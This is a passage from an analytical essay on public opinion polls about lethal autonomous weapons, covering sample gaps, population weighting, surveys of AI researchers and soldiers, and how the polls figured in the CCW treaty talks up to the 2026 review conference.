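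A narrower principle has much wider support. When the risk to civilians was the same, about 87% of respondents wanted a person to make the decision. Together with the majority that switched when the machine was safer, this suggests a rule that a person must make the decision to kill unless leaving it to a machine would put fewer civilians at risk. This rule fits the purpose of the clause, which is to protect people, better than a permanent ban or indifference to who decides. It still needs testing outside the United States and in scenarios other than a choice between drones, and some of the 87% may have chosen a person only because they distrust algorithms.

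The condition would be hard to apply. Respondents in the experiment were told that data from earlier operations had established which drone was safer. In a real war, the army that wants to use the weapon would usually hold the data, and the public would have to decide whether to believe it. If people did not, and nobody trusted by both sides could confirm that the weapon was safer, their objection would persist even after the technology had improved.

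## Whose opinions have been measured?

The "public" in the Martens Clause could mean each country's own public, all of humanity, or only the people who know enough about the weapons to judge them. Pollsters have measured opinion well in a few rich countries, especially the United States, but their data on the rest of the world have large gaps. The informed people they have surveyed are mostly specialists.

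### Who is missing from the samples

Ipsos has run the broadest surveys with sizeable national samples, but the 26 countries it surveyed in 2018 included only one in Africa, South Africa. The survey left out Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh, four of the world's ten most populous countries.

Ipsos surveys members of online panels, so people without internet access cannot take part. It considers its samples representative, within the ages covered, in 16 of the 26 countries. In the other ten (Brazil, China, Colombia, India, Israel, Mexico, Peru, Russia, South Africa and Turkey), it describes its respondents as more affluent and connected than the population. Nobody over 64 took part in 2018, which probably lowered the measured opposition a little. The effect of leaving out poorer people is harder to predict.

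People in a war zone have the most at stake, since an autonomous weapon might defend them or kill them. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that their nine-country survey of early 2026 covers no active conflict zone. They mention Ukraine, where autonomous drones have become important to the defence against Russia. Ukraine is also missing from Ipsos's list of countries, as are the Palestinian territories. Ipsos did poll Israelis in 2018 and again in autumn 2024, during the war in Gaza, but its 2024 release gives no percentages.

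Ukrainians might be more accepting of autonomous weapons than other Europeans. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI, and Ukrainians have more reason to distrust Russia than people in those countries do. But Ukrainians have also been attacked with drones, which might make them less accepting, and only a poll in Ukraine could show which effect is stronger.

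Governments can also control who surveys their public. Bode, Huelss and colleagues planned to survey people in China, Japan, Russia and the United States for *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024). YouGov, which ran the survey, did not get legal approval from the Chinese and Russian authorities, so the researchers replaced those countries with France and India.

Ipsos has polled in China and Russia, but people there may be guarded when asked about their government's weapons. In the nine-country survey, Chinese respondents rated their trust in China to behave responsibly at 6.17 out of 7, while Americans gave the United States 4.64. National pride could explain the Chinese rating as easily as caution. Caution would not necessarily make respondents sound more favourable to the weapons, either. The Chinese government supported a ban on using them in 2018, so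 the 60% of Chinese respondents who told Ipsos they opposed their use in war were agreeing with official policy.

### Counting countries or counting people

The headline figure of the 2018 Ipsos survey, 61% opposed, depends on how much weight each country gets. In India 37% were opposed, and in China 60%. If the two populations were equal, the average would be (37 + 60) ÷ 2 = 48.5%. Opponents would then be a minority across the two countries combined, which together had about two billion adults, more than a third of the world's total.

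The next table extends the calculation to all 26 countries, weighting each by a rounded estimate of its 2018 adult population. A 5% error in any one estimate would change the result by at most about a quarter of a point.

| | Adults (millions) | Share opposed | Opponents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 920 | 37% | 340 |
| China | 1,110 | 60% | 670 |
| The other 24 countries, weighted by population | 1,330 | 58% | 770 |
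| All 26 countries | 3,360 | 53% | 1,780 |

Weighting by population lowers opposition from 61% to 53% and raises support from 22% to 33%. Most of the change comes from India, which has 27% of the adults in the surveyed countries but had only 3% of the respondents. Both the weighted and unweighted results depend on an assumption about how much each country's opinions should count.

| Method | Result | Assumption |
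|---|---|---|
| Average of the 26 national figures | 61% opposed | Every country counts equally, so Hungary matters as much as India |
| Share of all 18,795 respondents | 61% opposed | A country counts in proportion to its sample, so Australia matters twice as much as Russia |
| Average weighted by adult population | 53% opposed | Every adult counts equally, and each sample resembles its country's whole population |
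| Number of countries with a majority opposed | 22 of 26 | Only the side of the 50% line matters, not the distance from it |

Weighting countries by sample size is hard to justify on principle, since Ipsos chose the sizes for practical reasons. Counting countries equally is easier to defend. Each state has one vote at a treaty conference, and a view held in many different societies is better evidence of a shared conscience than one that prevails in a few very large countries.

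If the clause refers to humanity as a whole, however, it is hard to see why a Hungarian should count for more than a hundred times as much as an Indian. Counting people equally fits that reading better, but it relies on the weakest data. About three quarters of the adults in the table live in the ten countries whose samples Ipsos does not consider representative. Each of the 576 Indian respondents represents about 1.6 million adults, many of whom have no internet connection. If the Indian figure were wrong by ten points, the 26-country result would be wrong by almost three.

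The 26 countries also have only about 63% of the world's 5.3 billion adults. Even if every national figure were exact, worldwide opposition could be anywhere from 34% (if nobody in the other countries opposed the weapons) to 70% (if everybody did). Neither extreme is plausible, but the polls alone do not show that most of humanity is opposed.

### How far national figures can be compared

The usual margin of error for a random sample of 500 people is widest when they split evenly, at about 4.4 points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.044). To halve that margin, a pollster has to question four times as many people.

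Ipsos does not draw names at random, so instead of a margin of error it gives a "credibility interval", a similar range calculated from a statistical model. For 500 people it is 5 points, or 6.5 after allowing for weighting. If a panel has too few young men, for example, each of them counts for more, so the result depends on fewer people. In 2018 the weighting reduced a sample of 500 to the equivalent of about 333.

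Two countries with samples of 500 therefore have to differ by about nine points for the gap to be reliable (√(6.5² + 6.5²) ≈ 9.2). Turkey's 78% is reliably different from Israel's 41% but not from Hungary's 74%. A larger survey reduces only this kind of error. Surveying ten times as many Indians from the same online panel would give a more precise figure for Indians with internet access but no information about other Indians.

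In translation, the words for "oppose" or "autonomous" may be stronger in one language than in another, and respondents may use the answer scale differently. For the nine-country survey, Ipsos's translators turned a German questionnaire into English and the English version into the other languages, and linguists who had not worked on the translation checked the result. Jungherr and colleagues then tested whether the questions worked in the same way in every country, a property called measurement invariance.

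The ratings of the six military uses were related to one another in much the same way in every country, so the researchers could compare countries on how strongly different attitudes correlate. Comparing average scores requires a stricter test, which the questions failed when treated as a single scale and passed only narrowly when the researchers separated lethal from non-lethal uses. They therefore advise treating the country averages as approximate. The test needs several questions on the same subject, so it cannot be used on the single Ipsos question about supporting or opposing autonomous weapons.

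The language of a survey also affects who can answer it. Bode and colleagues gave their 510 Indian respondents the questionnaire in English, which most Indians do not speak. For the final open question, 15% of the Indian answers were invalid, including some copied from websites and others apparently written by an AI system.

In all nine countries, people agreed on average that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages ran from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Differences in how the question was translated might explain the gap between China and Germany, but they are unlikely to have turned disagreement into agreement in all nine countries. However, none of the nine is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

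Agreement across countries is also weaker evidence if people got their views from the same source. Bode and colleagues described four kinds of story about AI in war, drawn mostly from English-language fiction, and found that respondents in France, India, Japan and the United States recognised them. Some named *The Terminator*. In the same research, 57% of Indian and 51% of American respondents said popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such weapons. But few could explain how, so the influence may be smaller than these numbers suggest.

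People in the four countries also gave different reasons. Some Japanese respondents objected to war itself rather than to autonomy. Several Indians wrote that AI would protect their army. Americans worried most about the wrong people controlling the technology, and less about machines rebelling. Japan is known for its friendly fictional robots, yet Japanese respondents were overwhelmingly negative about AI weapons. A public's fondness for robots in daily life is therefore a poor guide to its view of armed ones.

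### People with no settled view

The "not sure" share in a poll includes only people who admit they have no settled view. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, it was 7% in Colombia, 8% in China and 38% in Japan.

Bode and colleagues also found that Japanese respondents were the most uncertain, and mention research suggesting that East Asians avoid extreme answers. The nine-country survey casts doubt on that explanation, because the hesitation does not seem to extend to East Asians in general. Respondents could choose "cannot assess" for each of six military uses of AI, and on average only 6.6% did so in China and 7.2% in Taiwan, compared with 28.5% in France.

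About 12% of the 9,000 people in that survey rated none of the six uses. They were more likely to be older, female and less educated, and to reject killing by machines on principle. Leaving out people who give no answer therefore tends to understate principled opposition. Jungherr and colleagues avoided this by estimating the missing ratings from each person's other answers.

Many people who could not rate a weapon still had a view on the principle. In France, 904 of 1,000 people rated the statement that machines should never decide about life and death, but only 674 rated the defence system that destroys enemy units by itself. In the United States, the numbers were 928 and 779. This matters for the clause because people can have a moral view about who should decide to kill without understanding a weapon system. But general statements also take less thought to answer, so people may have made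 up some of the extra answers on the spot.

Bode and colleagues doubt that public opinion can support a claim under the Martens Clause when so many people are uncertain. When they asked people to explain how fiction had influenced their views on regulation, 76% of Japanese respondents, 58% of French, 50% of Indians and 42% of Americans said they did not know. The doubt is reasonable, but these answers are weak evidence for it, because few people can explain how films have shaped their political views. The researchers also say that the question required a lot of introspection.

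People may also lack settled views when few of them answer "not sure." In the March 2026 poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, only 14% were unsure whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to kill, yet the answers to that question were hard to reconcile with the answers about human approval.

Support may be shallower than opposition. *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2022) reports that 40.7% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in autumn 2018 were somewhat or very supportive of autonomous weapons, on a four-point scale with no middle option. In the Ipsos survey of the same season, which let people say they were not sure, 24% of Americans supported the weapons and 52% opposed them. The questions differed in other ways, but support was 17 points lower in the Ipsos survey while opposition was only about seven points lower,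 which suggests that many supporters on the four-point scale would have chosen "not sure" if they could.

Horowitz and colleagues repeated their questions in autumn 2020 with a new sample of 1,000 to find out whether the pandemic had made Americans more willing to rely on autonomous technologies.

| Technology | Supportive in 2018 | Supportive in 2020 | Did experience with AI go with more support? |
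|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 47.7% | 49.9% | Yes, in both years |
| Autonomous surgery | 45.3% | 38.1% | Yes, in both years |
| Autonomous cyber defence | 57.6% | 47.3% | Yes, in both years |
| Autonomous weapons | 40.7% | 31.0% | Only in 2018 |

Support for the weapons fell by almost ten points, more than chance would easily explain. Support for cyber defence fell about as much, so the cause was probably not specific to weapons that kill.

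People with more experience of AI were more supportive of autonomous cars and surgery, but in 2020 they were not more supportive of autonomous weapons. This is some evidence that opposition to these weapons does not come only from unfamiliarity with AI. The evidence is limited because respondents reported their own experience, and using AI at work or at home teaches people little about warfare. The recorded scores also ran from 0 to 2 in 2018 and from 0 to 5 in 2020, so part of the difference between the years may come from the change in scale.

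General optimism about AI may matter more than experience with it. Optimism was the strongest predictor of support in the nine-country survey, and Jungherr and colleagues cite earlier research consistent with this. One of those studies, by Lillemäe, Talves and Wagner, concerns military AI in Estonia, which its title calls a "techno-optimistic society". If countries differ in how optimistic they are about technology, some of the variation in national polls on weapons has little to do with conscience.

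### AI researchers

AI researchers are an obvious group to ask if public conscience means the conscience of informed people. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked whether respondents would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on particular military uses of AI. Of those who answered about lethal autonomous weapons, 58% were strongly opposed, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics.

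Many said they would act on their view if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, with 31% saying they would resign or threaten to and 25% saying they would speak out publicly. Someone prepared to lose a job seems closer to obeying a dictate of conscience than someone who only ticks "strongly oppose", even if fewer would actually resign than say they would.

Only 524 (17%) of the 3,030 researchers the team contacted responded. Respondents were more likely to work in universities than non-respondents, and 91% were men. People with strong feelings about military work may also have been more willing to take part. The survey is also from 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed some minds.

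The researchers know better than most people how machine learning fails, so their opinion is valuable on whether the weapons would hit the wrong targets, but they have no special authority on whether an accurate machine should be allowed to kill. They also trust the armed forces less than the public does. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73, while the public's rating was 1.56. Some of their opposition may therefore concern who would own the weapons. On average they slightly favoured military research on logistics, so they do not oppose all military work.

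### Soldiers and their families

Soldiers have a different claim to be heard, because the Martens Clause protects combatants as well as civilians, and soldiers would both use autonomous weapons and face them. Polls have produced conflicting results about soldiers' views. Good Authority reports that service members and veterans were more opposed than civilians in Carpenter's 2013 survey.

In a November 2022 YouGov poll, 37% of current and former military personnel thought it morally acceptable for a military AI robot to decide whether to kill someone, compared with 21% of all respondents and 15% of people with a relative who serves or has served.

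Carpenter asked how people felt about a trend towards autonomous weapons, while the questionnaire for the 2022 poll, YouGov's *Morality*, asked whether it was "morally acceptable or unacceptable" for the robots to decide without human intervention. A question that stresses morality seems unlikely to make soldiers more accepting, so wording probably does not explain the reversal. Opinion in the armed forces may have changed in the nine years between the surveys as troops became used to drones.

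The poll also included few current and former military personnel. About 7% of American adults have served, so a sample of 1,000 would include roughly 70 of them, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Acceptance in this group could be anywhere from 26% to 48%. That range is still above the figure for the whole public, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Even at 48%, most of them would not have called the robots acceptable, so the poll gives defenders of autonomous weapons little basis for claiming that the people who would fight beside these weapons support them.

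## How have campaigners and states used the polls in treaty talks?

Speakers in treaty talks can cite a poll as legal evidence of what public conscience dictates, or as a political reason for a government to give its citizens the treaty they want. Campaigners have nearly always asked for a treaty, which is a political request, but they have often phrased it in the legal language of the Martens Clause.

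### The polls and the diplomatic calendar

States held three informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons under the CCW, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference replaced them with a standing Group of Governmental Experts open to every party, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). Most of the major polls came out around the time of a step in these talks.

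| Poll | Diplomatic setting | What states did next |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter presents the 2013 YouGov survey | First experts' meeting, May 2014 | Held more experts' meetings |
| Open Roboethics initiative makes a statement to the CCW, 2015 | Year of the second experts' meeting | Held a third meeting |
| First Ipsos survey, January 2017 | A month after the decision to create the expert group | Opened the group's first session in November 2017 |
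| Ipsos for the campaign, published January 2019 | Year of two expert group sessions | Agreed on 11 non-binding principles |
| YouGov for the campaign, published November 2019 | Annual CCW meeting | Endorsed the principles |
| Ipsos for the campaign, published February 2021 | Run-up to the Sixth Review Conference in December | Continued talks without a mandate to negotiate |
| Ipsos for Lex International, autumn 2024 | Run-up to a General Assembly vote | Passed a second resolution on the weapons |

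Academics supplied the first two sets of data. Carpenter surveyed a single country and the Open Roboethics initiative surveyed volunteers, so neither survey could show delegates what the world thought, but both replaced guesses with some information. From 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the main surveys and could choose when to publish them. This is normal for an advocacy group, but it meant that delegates usually heard about public opinion from one side of the debate, at a time that suited that side.

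The most important institutional step, the creation of the expert group, came before Ipsos first polled on autonomous weapons, so the Ipsos surveys cannot have caused it. The campaign's own polls were followed by decisions that disappointed it, and no poll was followed by the result its sponsor wanted. The polls may still have had an effect, because states might have done even less without them.

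Fieldwork for the Lex International survey began just before the General Assembly's disarmament committee met. The Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there as it can in the CCW. But the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, and the 2023 resolution had already passed by 152 votes to 4, so a poll could add little.

### What governments say about public conscience

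Governments that resist a treaty have addressed the Martens Clause directly. In a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons, the United States told the expert group that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, let alone one that does not yet exist. It accepted that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience are a useful framework for discussing the ethics of automation in war. Russia argued in a working paper the following year that humanity and public conscience cannot by themselves justify banning or restricting a weapon.

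Both governments rejected the broad reading of the clause. Neither argued that the public approves of autonomous weapons, so even a poll in which 90% of respondents were opposed would not settle the dispute, which is about whether public opinion matters legally. Russia has also raised considerations that would limit the weight of public conscience even if it did matter. Jurist reports that at the November 2026 review conference, Russia pointed to an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

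Supporters of a treaty have generally invoked conscience without survey data. The Vatican's objection that no person decides to kill when autonomous weapons are used rests on a moral teaching, so a contrary poll would not change it. The governments that Human Rights Watch counted on the side of public conscience in 2018 had mostly spoken of the need for human control, not of what their citizens believed. In September 2026 Austria told a preparatory meeting for the review conference that only work towards a concrete outcome could fulfil "the expectations of the global community", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. This is close to an argument from public opinion, but Austria cited no survey.

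Austria was typical in this. UN transcripts from that meeting and from the expert group's last two days contain statements by 14 governments, including Brazil, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and Turkey. None of these statements mentions a poll, public conscience or the Martens Clause. The omission is only weak evidence of what the governments consider important, because the chair had asked for brief reactions to a draft. It does show that there is little room for surveys once the talks turn to wording.

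Campaigners can present polls at the talks, subject to conditions. When the group's final session opened on 31 August 2026, Russia agreed to the rules on participation by non-governmental organisations only on the understanding that these organisations would not politicise the work or accuse any state party, and said its agreement would lapse if they did (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A campaigner could probably still present a global average, but saying there that most Russians oppose what their government is defending would be riskier.

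Side events allow campaigners more freedom. The UN's disarmament office lists three by Stop Killer Robots during the group's 2026 sessions (UNODA, 2026). Their subjects were the state of the talks, humanitarian and rights concerns, and investors. None was announced as being about opinion research, which suggests that the polls were less important to the campaign than in 2019.

### The position of the Red Cross

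The ICRC might seem the likeliest body to argue from the Martens Clause, since it promotes the laws of war and wrote the guide under which a weapon can fail a review for offending public conscience. Its contribution to the final session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), mentions neither the clause nor public conscience. It proposes two additions to the draft:

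1. A ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people.
2. A rule that armies may use the remaining autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships.

The argument for the first proposal is mostly about consequences. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons. The second proposal also concerns error, because a tank is always a military object, but a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes it.

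In public, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, uses moral language. In a joint statement with her in August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", referring to the autonomous targeting of humans (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). This moral language and the paper the ICRC wrote for government lawyers support the same ban. But if the ICRC thought that public conscience gave the moral objection legal force, one would expect the paper to include that argument.

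The ICRC also describes its proposed prohibitions as "additional and complementary to existing IHL", the laws of war. This suggests that it does not think public conscience has already made the weapons unlawful. It did not rely on the disputed clause in arguing for its proposed wording, but that may have been a tactical choice rather than a legal view. It may have judged that an argument about surrendering soldiers would persuade more delegates.

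### The clause in UN and CCW texts

The 11 guiding principles that CCW states endorsed in 2019 affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They mention "relevant ethical perspectives" as a guide to further work but do not contain the Martens Clause. In its 2023 resolution, the General Assembly listed ethical perspectives alongside humanitarian, legal, security and technological ones and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, but it did not invoke public conscience either.

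Guterres published those views in 2024, in a report that called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that must not be crossed. The report repeated a joint call by the UN and the ICRC in October 2023 for world leaders to finish negotiating a binding instrument by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Guterres was asking states to prohibit such targeting by treaty, which is different from saying that the public conscience already prohibits it.

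In resolution 80/57, adopted in 2025, the UN General Assembly stated that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. It also recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. Most respondents in the Prague drone experiment preferred the machine for that reason, so states that want limits on the weapons have accepted, at least in principle, the best argument against a total ban.

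The expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), repeats the clause almost exactly from the CCW's preamble, including "the dictates of public conscience". The draft records the wording that had provisional consensus on 18 December 2025. The clause is the last of five general statements, after four that affirm the existing laws of war. The prohibitions in the next part all depend on existing law. For example, armies may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects "as required by IHL".

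This arrangement fits the narrow and moderate readings better than the broad one. The drafters restated the clause as a reminder that the law's general principles still apply, and derived no prohibition from it. Provisional consensus also means that no government, including Russia's and the United States', was blocking the paragraph at the time. Russia and the United States could accept the clause in a text about autonomous weapons because they do not think it prohibits those weapons.

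The clause probably survived the drafting of 2026. The ICRC's references to the July version place the definition in paragraph 25 and the start of the prohibitions in paragraph 31, with five paragraphs between them, as in December. On 3 September the chair listed the main changes in the next version, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The list mentions removing a phrase from paragraph 27 and the whole paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring the weapons, but not removing the clause. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, after further late changes.

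Some governments limited in advance what anyone could infer from that consensus. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey said that wording such as "must" reflected only obligations each state already had, and that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as customary law. It also pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the modern Martens Clause. France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. A lawyer citing the report as evidence of *opinio juris*, or of what governments think conscience requires, would have to account for these statements.

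The wording of the clause also creates a problem for campaigners, because it protects people "in cases not covered" by the CCW, its protocols or other agreements. If states add a protocol on autonomous weapons, it will cover those weapons, at least on the questions it answers. A weak protocol could therefore hurt the argument from public conscience more than having no protocol, because a government could reply that states had considered the matter and chosen their rules. A protocol that repeats the clause would leave some room for the argument on questions it doesn't settle.

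### What the review conference decided

Supporters of a treaty had reason to expect a majority before the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later there were over 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the 128. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the expert group's final report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

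During the conference, Stop Killer Robots announced a larger number in the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiations. Being open to a negotiation is a weaker commitment than supporting its result, so the headline number combines different positions, as some headlines about polls do. Even so, the campaign's main evidence of support in 2026 was a count of governments, which is more useful in the CCW than a percentage of the public because only governments take part in the decision.

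Neither number could overcome the consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol, and a proposal to negotiate one by 2028 had the backing of a clear majority early in the week. Over the last day and night, in closed meetings, the text went through these stages:

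1. On Friday afternoon, states considered negotiating a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate".
2. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
3. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
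4. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which paid for the 2024 Ipsos survey and has a stake in the subject. Some of the account also relies on what delegates said in the hallways. The outcome is not in doubt. According to Jurist, the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the two-year drafting mandate as a significant step forward.

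The public hardly featured in the reactions. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots warned that delay puts civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, complained that the CCW's consensus principle had prevailed over "the voices of the majority", apparently meaning the majority of states. Løvold concludes that states that want rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty made that way would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would not bind them unless they joined. Polls might be more useful there, because each government would have to decide whether to join, and voters could press hesitant governments to do so.

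### Governments and their own publics

If public opinion strongly influenced governments' positions, the governments whose publics most oppose autonomous weapons should be the strongest supporters of a treaty. The table compares the 2020–21 Ipsos results in six countries with what their governments have said or done.

| Country | Public opinion | Government position |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 73% opposed | Rejects a binding instrument, and rejects the expert group's work as a step towards one |
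| Brazil | 62% opposed | Helped to lead the push for a binding protocol |
| Russia | 58% opposed | Sees no convincing case for new prohibitions |
| United States | 55% opposed | Prefers voluntary norms |
| China | 53% opposed | Supports developing rules by consensus; backed a ban on use, but not development, in 2018 |
| India | 56% in favour | Voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution and abstained in 2024 |

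Brazil and India are the only countries in the table where the government's position clearly matches public opinion. Turkey's public is the most opposed to autonomous weapons, yet its government is among the most explicit in rejecting a treaty. Turkey is a major exporter of armed drones, and its closing statement to the expert group insisted that the report must not affect legitimate research, development and "industrial activities", or require states to share source code or training data. The government's interest in this industry is a likelier explanation for its position than the Ipsos results.

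The match between public opinion and government policy in Brazil is also weak evidence that opinion shaped policy. In 2018 the government joined Austria and Chile in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument, before a clear majority of Brazilians opposed autonomous weapons. Ipsos found that year that 46% opposed them, below the average for the countries surveyed. India's government and public agree, but a government with a large army and two nuclear-armed rivals would probably be wary of a treaty whatever the polls showed.

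The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025. No poll shows a matching swing in public opinion. The change of administration in January 2025 explains the reversal much better than public opinion does.

The United States is the only one of the six countries whose 2018 sample Ipsos considered representative, so some of the percentages may be far off. Six countries picked for contrast also cannot show how opinion and policy are related in general. But they are enough to rule out a strong and simple link, because the policies of Turkey and Brazil differ in the opposite direction from what their polls would suggest, and American policy changed between two administrations without a matching change in opinion.

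### Whether polls can change a government's position

Human Rights Watch counted 30 states in favour of a ban in 2020. Ipsos had polled the public in only six of them (Argentina, Brazil, China, Colombia, Mexico and Peru). The other 24, including Austria, Pakistan, Uganda and the Vatican, took their position without an Ipsos result for their own country. Some may have noticed the global averages, but polls in countries such as Hungary and Canada seem unlikely to have put pressure on Uganda.

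Research on the campaign's strategy suggests why polls have achieved so little. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2021) compare the campaign with those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines, looking at the issue, the actors and the institution in which states negotiated. They conclude that the campaign is unlikely to obtain a binding instrument because it copied earlier successes without adapting to its own subject. Unlike a landmine, which anyone can recognise, autonomy is a function that an army can add to many kinds of weapon. They recommend changing the forum, the arguments and the type of rule.

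Polls fit well with the older campaign model, in which a revolted public can force governments to give up a weapon, because widespread opposition is evidence of revulsion. But landmine campaigners also had survivors who could describe what the weapon had done to them, and poll results are a poor substitute for that testimony. When most of the polls came out, autonomous weapons had no comparable victims.

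Rosert and Sauer had earlier advised campaigners, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019), to base their case on human dignity because better technology could undermine arguments about harm to civilians. This advice creates a dilemma for campaigns that also want to cite polls, because in the Prague experiments the risk to civilians influenced people's choices far more than dignity or responsibility did. Rosendorf and colleagues' advice to combine the two arguments is a way around the problem.

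Experiments show that opinion data can change politicians' decisions under some conditions. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters before a special session of the state legislature on spending proposals. They sent district-level results to a randomly chosen half of the legislators, who were then much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wished. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the information itself probably caused the difference.

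Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) tested something closer to weapons policy in *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*. They gave members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, a scenario about using force and varied what the members read about public support. Members who read that the public favoured force were more willing to use it. Their answers had no political consequences, so the effect on a real decision could be smaller.

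Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter found a much smaller effect in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021). They invited 2,346 American legislators to visit a website with data on their constituents' views. Only 11% did so, despite repeated contact, and those who looked were no more accurate about those views afterwards. The results probably differ partly because the New Mexico legislators had received a result for their own district on a question they were about to vote on, while Kalla and Porter offered general data that legislators had to look up themselves.

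Polls on autonomous weapons report a national or global average, usually years before any decision, and the diplomats at the talks are unelected and act on instructions. Løvold writes that Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow agreement to negotiations of any kind, and showing that person a survey in Geneva could not have changed this. To affect the talks, a poll would have to influence ministers or legislators in the capital well before the meeting. That is most plausible in countries with competitive elections, which makes the United States a better target than Russia.

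Politicians respond to opinions that might lose them votes, and few people choose a candidate because of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic briefly brought the subject into domestic politics in 2026. Voters in both parties largely agreed that a person should make the final decision to use lethal force, so an elected official could have supported such a rule without offending either side. The American position at the review conference eight months later gives no sign that anyone in the administration supported one.

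### Evidence for everyone or pressure on some

The two uses of polls also carry different obligations. A campaigner applying political pressure may choose the most useful result for each government. For example, a campaigner can fairly tell Turkish ministers that 73% of Turks surveyed opposed the weapons and leave out the Indian responses, because the claim is only about Turkey. The campaign did much the same when it highlighted majorities against the weapons in five countries that were developing them.

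A campaigner who uses the polls as legal evidence has to count the unfavourable results too. If 73% opposition in Turkey is evidence of what the public conscience forbids, 56% support in India is evidence that it is divided. Anyone who discounts the Indian result, perhaps because online panels reach mainly wealthier Indians, has to discount the Turkish result for the same reason. India's government has not cited the survey in its favour in any of the UN statements and votes described here. It has not needed to, since other states have not relied on polls against it.
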